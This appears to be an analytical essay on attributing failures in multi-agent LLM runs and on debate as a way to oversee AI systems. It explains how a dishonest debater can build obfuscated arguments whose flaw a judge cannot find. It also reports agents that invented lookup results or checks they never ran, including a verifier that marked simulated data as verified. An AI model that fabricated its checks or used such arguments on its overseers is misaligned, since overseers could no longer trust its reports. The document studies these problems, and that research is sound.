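The two conditions can give different results, as in the question about the old bridge. Suppose fetching the document for the three lookups is a separate step, so someone could correct it.

| Errors in the run | Fatal errors | Single corrections that save the run |
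|---|---|---|
| Document | Document | Document |
| Document, lookup 1 | Document | Document |
| Lookups 1 and 2 | None | Either lookup |
| Document, price index | Both | None |
| All three lookups | None | None |

When the document and the price index are both wrong, either error alone would have spoiled the answer, so correcting only one of them doesn't help. The run therefore contains two single-point failures but no decisive error. When lookups 1 and 2 both misread the document, neither misreading is fatal on its own, but correcting either one restores the correct majority. The decisive error is then lookup 1's misreading, because it came first.

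With the probabilities used earlier, the bridge system fails in 8.5 per cent of runs, and a single correction would prevent about 96 per cent of those failures. In about 30 per cent of the failed runs, the decisive error is a misreading, which is a masked failure. Lookup 1 gets two-thirds of these labels, lookup 2 gets a third and lookup 3 gets none, although the three are equally reliable. An engineer who only counted the labels would conclude that lookup 1 needed the most work.

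Common causes are also hard to label. If the document came with the prompt, the trace has no step where it was chosen. All three lookups then copy the wrong cost, and correcting any one of them leaves the other two in the majority. So the run has no decisive error, even though one bad source made it fail.

However, the definition doesn't need a fixed tree. If the system wrongly classifies the bridge's funding as private and then gets a wrong cost from the company's accounts, correcting the classification sends it to the public accounts instead. The definition covers this case even though the trace contains no lookups in the public accounts. But those lookups would fail 2.8 per cent of the time, so the correction only makes success very likely, whereas the definition requires a yes-or-no answer.

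### When no single correction is enough

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right answer. If the document and the index are both wrong, the set contains both. If all three lookups are wrong, correcting any two is enough. For a fixed tree, this is a smallest hitting set of the minimal cut sets that occurred, much like a diagnosis in Reiter's theory. The definition handles the two-error case well, but Rafi and colleagues mostly look for single steps because the benchmark labels only one step per run.

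*DCFA* chooses the single step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of its examples, agents had to find a missing character in a program. The web surfer returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up an answer from them. Correcting either of the first two steps would have helped, but not enough, so the decisive error is the assistant's made-up answer.

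The method behind this choice seems questionable when errors are independent. It corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the run, has a model simulate each outcome, and credits each step with the improvement its correction adds. Suppose the document and the price index are both wrong, and each answer is scored only as right or wrong. Correcting the document doesn't improve the score, because the answer is still wrong. Correcting the index as well makes the answer right, so the index gets all the credit merely because it came later.

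### How EMFA searches a trace

The method of Liao and colleagues, EMFA, has five stages:

1. It finds the step at which the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer. A language model lists what a right answer must satisfy, using only the question, so that mistakes in the run can't influence the list.
2. It divides the trace into subtasks and draws an arrow from each step that produces information to the steps that use it.
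3. It follows the arrows backwards from the failure to find the steps that may have contributed. A model then goes through these steps in order and notes where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. The model also looks for loops in which the agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress.
4. It selects at most two candidates from the spreading errors and at most two from the loops.
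5. For each candidate, a model judges whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. If several would, rules about responsibility decide between them, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out.

EMFA doesn't rerun the system with the correction. It uses a model to predict what would have happened, whereas Zhu and colleagues reran everything after each corrected step. Liao and colleagues point out that the human experts also relied on judgement. A match between EMFA and a label therefore shows that the model's prediction agrees with the experts' judgement, but it doesn't show that the correction works.

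### Comparing EMFA with FALAT

Rafi and colleagues begin FALAT's search by having a model describe how the task should go. The model sees the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps that led to that answer. This is sensible because an agent misled by an early mistake often takes later steps that look reasonable.

FALAT then compares pairs of suspicious steps and labels how they relate. Several of its labels resemble distinctions in fault-tree analysis. A "dead end" is a step whose output nobody uses, so an error there has no consequences. A "correction" means a later step repaired the error, as happens when a check catches a recoverable error. A "follow-up" to a corrupted step may work properly on bad input, much like a component with a command fault. An "error shift" introduces a new deviation or turns an earlier one into a different error.

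A model examines up to three remaining candidates and picks the earliest one that introduced an error and whose correction would recover the answer. It then compares this step with the two steps on either side, and can class a step as "contributing" if it was not sufficient to cause the failure by itself. Sufficiency is the test for a single-point failure, and applying it could lead FALAT to reject both misread lookups in the bridge example, even though correcting either would make the run succeed.

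The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right agent and the exact step. CHIEF is an earlier method that also builds a causal graph. FALAT's figures come from its best configuration on each set.

| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
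| Whole trace in one prompt | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| FALAT | 73.0 | 29.1 | 68.0 | 46.0 |
| EMFA | 74.14 | 32.76 | 66.67 | 50.00 |

Liao and colleagues report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best step accuracies. The first gain equals two of the 58 hand-crafted runs, and the second equals five or six of the 126 algorithm-generated runs. The second gain is 4.0 points when measured against FALAT's best configuration. EMFA still identifies the wrong step in two-thirds of the hand-crafted runs and half of the algorithm-generated ones.

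The gains also depend on the underlying model. EMFA did best with GPT-4o. With three newer models, its step accuracy was 25 to 29 per cent on the hand-crafted runs and about 40 per cent on the others, no better than CHIEF's published figures. CHIEF is just as sensitive to the choice of model. It scored only 10 to 17 per cent on the hand-crafted runs when Rafi and colleagues ran it with other models. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little unless the methods use the same model.

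*DCFA* reports a higher figure, 53.17 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs, but unlike EMFA it uses the correct answer to the question, which someone debugging a system often won't have.

Tracing how errors spread seems to help. When Liao and colleagues removed the candidates that came from spreading errors, EMFA found the right step in only one of the 58 hand-crafted runs. An approximate location may be good enough for a human reviewer. At best, FALAT came within five steps of the labelled step in 53 per cent of the hand-crafted runs, some of which have more than 100 steps.

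### How reliable the labels are

The experts who labelled Who&When were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, so a method could be right and still be marked wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently marked the critical step in each of 110 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. No two annotators chose the same step in 24 of the runs, even though they had details of the failure that the automated methods did not receive, and a rule to choose the earliest step if several mistakes were responsible. The released benchmark leaves those runs out, so it probably makes the task look more clear-cut than it is.

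Some of the disagreement may come from the definition rather than from carelessness. If two independent errors were each enough to make the run fail, no step satisfies the definition, but the annotators still have to choose a step.

### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from a collection called MAD. They recorded more than one step per failure, noting the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, how it spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

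Claude, a language model, annotated the traces. A separate instance read each trace in full and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol, citing a step or line wherever a field required one. Wang and colleagues have not measured how well these annotations agree with human ones, and they expect that a human check might change some classifications. Their results are probably more reliable on where an error first appears than on what kind of error it is.

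In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67 per cent of the run's length. In 42 per cent of all 95 runs, the original fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26 per cent, an agent made something up, such as a lookup result or a check it had never performed.

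The annotator's origin matched the human label in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, came before it in 37 and came after it in 11. When it came earlier, the plan or the list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. Wang and colleagues don't treat this as a contradiction, because an origin and a decisive error are different things. But the decisive error should be the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, and correcting the assumption would often have done that. Some of the 37 labels are therefore probably too late, unless the annotator traced the faults back too far.

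In most of the 11 runs with a later origin, the agents had repaired the labelled error, and a different fault caused the failure. The label is wrong in those runs, because correcting an error that the agents had already corrected would not have prevented the failure.

In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, causally independent fault also reached the failure. This suggests that runs without a single decisive error are much more common in practice than in the bridge example, where they make up about 4 per cent of failures. It doesn't prove that either fault alone would have been enough.

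### Checks that don't recover anything

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), no agent acted on it. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

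An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, or 31 per cent. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. In a typical case, the orchestrator detected that the agents were stuck in a loop and gave them a new plan, but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop. The loop then came back in a different form.

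Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so these figures are not miss rates. A check that caught 99 per cent of errors would still look useless in a sample of the runs it failed to save. The finding that no response removed the error is also nearly true by definition, because the annotator recorded the fault whose consequences reached the failure, and a fault the agents had fully repaired would not normally qualify. To estimate how often a check works, an analyst has to count every error it should have caught, including those in runs that succeeded.

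The study does show what can go wrong after a check has access to the evidence. The "missed check" in a recoverable error's minimal cut set covers several different failures. For the bridge, it belongs above an OR gate:

- The check misses the wrong price (OR)
  - The reviewer does not notice it
  - The reviewer notices it but does nothing
  - The repair leaves the wrong price in use

Suppose the reviewer notices 90 per cent of wrong prices, acts on 80 per cent of those, and repairs 70 per cent of the ones acted on. The check then removes about half of the wrong prices, whereas the figure would be 90 per cent if every detected error were repaired. If the reviewer can write comments but nothing in the system changes the price in response, the error is unrecoverable and therefore fatal, and the check doesn't belong in the tree.

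Restoring an earlier state has similar limits. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it would have repeated the failure, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. Retrying from a bad plan provides little redundancy because both attempts share a common cause of failure.

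The annotator thought that an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have caught the error in 74 per cent of the runs, and that rechecking beliefs against the environment would have caught it in 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test either remedy, and a judge built on a similar model might overlook the same evidence as the agents.

### Answers that no agent wrote

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same unusual ending. The language model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator crashed. The harness, the program that runs the agents and records their output, then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

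A text search of all 184 Who&When traces found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, or 45 per cent, and in none of the other 126 traces. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer. This result does not depend on the annotator's judgement, because the search looked for the same text in every trace.

A fault tree drawn from the list of agents would have no basic event for this crash, which illustrates the old complaint that a fault tree contains only the failures someone thought of. The content filter and the harness were part of the system but were not agents, so the experts had no label for them. The experts blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21.

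Some of those agents may have made mistakes that would have ruined the answer even without the orchestrator's crash. But if the orchestrator would still have crashed, correcting the labelled step would not have saved the run. EMFA, FALAT and the other methods all score higher on this set when they agree with such labels. An engineer who trusted the labels might spend weeks improving the web surfer when the first thing to fix was the handling of rejected requests.

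### What the graph can predict

All of these methods use the text the agents wrote. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a program can learn from the structure of the reasoning alone. They collected written reasoning from three open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and split it into steps. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, drew arrows between the steps and labelled each one, for instance as an inference or as background knowledge. After merging repeated steps, they gave the graph, without its text, to a neural network.

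On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the network was 65 to 71 per cent accurate at predicting whether the final answer was right. A simple prediction from the length of the reasoning was 58 to 66 per cent accurate.

When classifying individual steps, the network recognised 66.5 per cent of redundant steps and 65.2 per cent of relevant ones, where guessing would give about half. But it recognised only 7.9 per cent of hallucinated steps (those with an internal error such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim) and 7.0 per cent of partly hallucinated ones. The labels came from GPT-5 Mini, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

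We would expect this difference from fault-tree analysis, because a step's redundancy depends on its connections to other steps, while errors depend mostly on the step's content. A lookup that misreads the document has the same place in the tree as one that reads it correctly, so we can use the tree to work out what a misreading would do, but not whether one has happened.

The graph did contain some hints about errors. When a model wrote a step before the steps it depended on, that step was somewhat more likely to be hallucinated. Wrong answers were also associated with steps that merged many lines of reasoning. A step that needs ten independent inputs, each wrong 2 per cent of the time, fails 18 per cent of the time. But harder questions may require more merging, and Banfi and colleagues do not claim that these steps cause the errors.

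A weak signal can still help choose between several attempts at the same question. One of the models answered each of 600 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, five times, and 43.2 per cent of its answers were correct. Selecting the attempt with the most promising graph raised accuracy to 54.5 per cent, and also using the model's uncertainty about its words raised it to 56.1 per cent. A perfect selector would have reached 68.3 per cent.

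## How many steps must be checked in a large argument

Researchers who look for a decisive error already know that the run failed. A supervisor who receives a 1,000-step argument usually doesn't know whether its conclusion is right, and may have time to check only 50 steps. How much the supervisor can learn from those checks depends on the argument's minimal cut sets.

### Spot checks

Suppose *w* of an argument's *N* steps are wrong, and the supervisor checks *n* different steps at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

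1 − C(*N* − *w*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *n* is much smaller than *N*, this is close to 1 − (1 − *w*/*N*)^*n*.

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 steps chosen at random from an argument of 1,000. If every step is a single-point failure and one is wrong, the reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, and it has failed, the reviewer has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

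| Wrong steps in an argument of 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 777 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

The number of checks needed depends much less on the length of the argument than on the proportion of steps that must be wrong for it to fail. If an argument of a million steps fails only when a tenth of them are wrong, 29 checks are still enough.

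Suppose a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to have no errors or just enough to make its conclusion wrong. If 50 random checks find no errors, the chance that the conclusion is wrong falls from 50 to 49 per cent when every step is a single point of failure, but to less than half a per cent when it takes 100 errors to make the conclusion wrong. In the second case, finding one error doesn't refute the conclusion. The supervisor should compare the number of errors found with five, the average number that 50 checks would find if 100 steps were wrong.

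The formula assumes that the checker notices every error in the steps checked. If the checker notices only half of them, checking 50 of 1,000 steps will find a single wrong step only 2.5 per cent of the time. If 100 of the steps are wrong, it will find at least one 92.5 per cent of the time. The supervisor also has to choose the steps after the argument is complete, because otherwise its author could put the errors in steps that won't be checked.

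### Letting an opponent choose the step

If an opponent knows where the error in an argument is, only one step needs to be checked. In debate, a proposed method for training AI systems, two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which wins. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a simple version in which one debater writes out every step and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, however long the argument is.

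Some arguments are too long to write out. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 claims, each of which would take 1,000 steps to justify. The first debater could list the claims, let the second choose one, and justify only that one. This would take 2,000 steps instead of a million. But it works only if the second debater can tell which claim is false. If neither debater knows, the second may have to go through all the claims, which would take about a million steps.

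### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that people can construct such arguments on purpose. They had human debaters argue about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the mistake.

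Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments and show how to construct one in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong because a true statement cannot imply a false one.

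The debater then picks a new statement, B, and splits the claim "A" into "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The other claim splits in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Every claim is a single point of failure, but checking 50 at random would find the false one only about 5 per cent of the time.

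They also give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. An honest debater can show that it has smaller factors by running a fast test for primes and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor the number to reliably tell which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must also contain an error somewhere.

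Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Failing to find an error in the honest proof is then good evidence that it has none, but failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In the physics debates, they saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

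They conclude that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. In the table of spot checks, the first condition means being able to make 950 checks, and the second corresponds to the bottom row.

A judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which each step is necessary, because honest arguments can have that structure too. Two of the honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this requirement is probably unreasonable.

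The experiments show that obfuscation is possible but not how common it would be. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since written that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and that the general recipe may not work for every false statement.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the opponent construct related problems whose answers it already knows. For example, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask whether the product has a factor below X. A debater who can't answer has no good reason to be confident about RSA-2048. But this approach works for only some kinds of problem.

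### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a form of debate in which nobody has to locate the error. It has two AI systems with different jobs:

1. The prover splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. These probabilities may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
3. The prover chooses which subclaim to examine next, and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
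4. The prover splits the chosen subclaim, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

In each round, the judge compares the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims with its earlier probability for the claim they support. If the two are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If the prover predicted the wrong direction, the prover loses points. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds are worth more points, so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's error becomes apparent.

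Suppose a dishonest prover offers 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and state that exactly one is false. Whichever claim the prover chooses is almost certainly true, and if it is, the estimator's probability is only 0.1 percentage points too low, so the prover gains almost nothing even though the estimator never found the false claim.

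Brown-Cohen and Irving prove more generally that, no matter how the prover splits a false claim, an estimator with comparable computing power can produce probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The prover's predictions are then no better than chance, and it earns about zero on average. The result holds even for unstable arguments, where small errors about the subclaims can add up to a large error about the conclusion.

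An honest prover needs a stable argument. Suppose the conclusion is true and depends on 1,000 true steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest estimator could give each step an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being true, which implies a 37 per cent chance for the conclusion. The estimator is wrong by 63 points about the conclusion but by only 0.1 points about each step, and its probabilities are consistent. The honest prover therefore can't point to any step where the estimator has made a large error.

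Without stability, then, the prover may go unrewarded for true claims, but it still gains nothing from false ones. The guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so a judge can't use it to decide whether a particular argument is right. Irving also says that it requires the prover and the estimator to have similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover might hide a flaw that the estimator couldn't find.

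### The stability condition

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. This must hold even if the estimator assumes that errors in different subclaims occur together.

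The original definition considered only errors that stayed small whatever the answers to the other subclaims, and it required ρ to be less than 1. The vote among three lookups shows why this was too lenient. Suppose all three lookups are right, but the estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it treats the errors as independent, it will give the vote a 2.8 per cent chance of being wrong. But if it treats the errors as always occurring in pairs, with a 5 per cent chance for each of the three pairs, it will give the vote a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, while the chance for each lookup stays at 10 per cent. The correct value of ρ is therefore 1.5.

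If a conclusion fails whenever any *w* of its *N* steps are wrong, ρ is *N*/*w*. For an argument with 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000 if any single error is fatal and 10 if it takes 100 errors. If each step is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, there are at most *N*ε errors on average. Each failure requires at least *w* errors, so the conclusion fails at most a fraction ρε of the time. When such a conclusion has failed, 3ρ random checks give a supervisor at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

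### Stability and Birnbaum importance

A component's Birnbaum importance is the difference it makes to the probability that the system fails. A stable argument resembles a system whose components all have low Birnbaum importance. Brown-Cohen and Irving do not make this comparison, but it helps explain what their condition requires. Suppose each of 1,000 steps is independently wrong with probability 0.001. If any single error is fatal, each step has a Birnbaum importance of 0.37, the chance that the other 999 are right. If failure takes 100 errors, each step's importance is practically zero. The first argument is therefore the fragile one by both Birnbaum importance and Brown-Cohen and Irving's condition.

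Birnbaum importance and stability differ when errors occur together, because Birnbaum importance changes one component at a time, whereas stability covers every combination of errors. In the cooling system, each pump has an importance of 0.050, compared with 0.996 for the valve. But the pair of pumps contributes as much to ρ, which is 3, as the valve or the power supply does, because an estimator could claim that the pumps always fail together.

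An argument can therefore be unstable even if every step has low importance. Suppose 1,000 steps form 500 pairs, and the conclusion fails if both steps in any pair are wrong. With the same error probability of 0.001, each step has an importance of about 0.001, but ρ is 500. If a common cause makes both steps in one pair wrong, 50 random checks will miss both about 90 per cent of the time.

### Arguments in which every step is necessary

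Many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs, need every step. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that their stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate.

She was responding to the original definition, but the problem remains under the corrected one, which allows larger values of ρ but shrinks the reward an honest prover can count on by a factor of ρ at each level of the tree. If a prover splits an argument of 1,024 necessary steps in half ten times, each split has a ρ of 2, and the guaranteed reward is only about a two-thousandth of what is at stake in the last round. Such a small advantage might be too small to detect in training. If each claim instead depended on a vote among three subclaims, a tree of seven levels would have 2,187 steps at the bottom, but the guaranteed reward would be about a 26th of the final stake.

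Irving replied that stability is one of three requirements, and that the argument must also be compact and the prover must know the answers to its own subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving's main answer to the problem is to use independent evidence. They prove, under the original definition, that an argument has a stable version if enough independent evidence supports every claim a human has to judge. The stable version replaces each judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. Barnes partly agrees, since she thinks the honest debaters in her experiments could have used independent evidence more.

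Independent evidence can make an argument much more reliable. If 1,000 necessary steps are each wrong with probability 0.001, the conclusion fails 63 per cent of the time. If each step instead has three independent pieces of evidence, each misleading with probability 0.001, and is wrong only when at least two of them are misleading, the conclusion fails 0.3 per cent of the time.

But these votes don't make the argument stable in the corrected sense. They raise ρ from 1,000 to 1,500, because two misleading pieces of evidence out of 3,000 can overturn the conclusion. A dishonest estimator could claim that the evidence for each step tends to mislead in pairs, and the honest prover would have to show that it does not. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that a judge needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. They leave open whether people can tell if it is, and whether most questions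 have stable arguments in practice.

It is also unclear whether training would produce the behaviour the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly outperform the original models with 1 billion.

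Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training adjusts a model, and argue that it is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for this seems weak, because the prover often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was splitting. The experiment can't show how the incentives would affect a model that splits claims competently. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.
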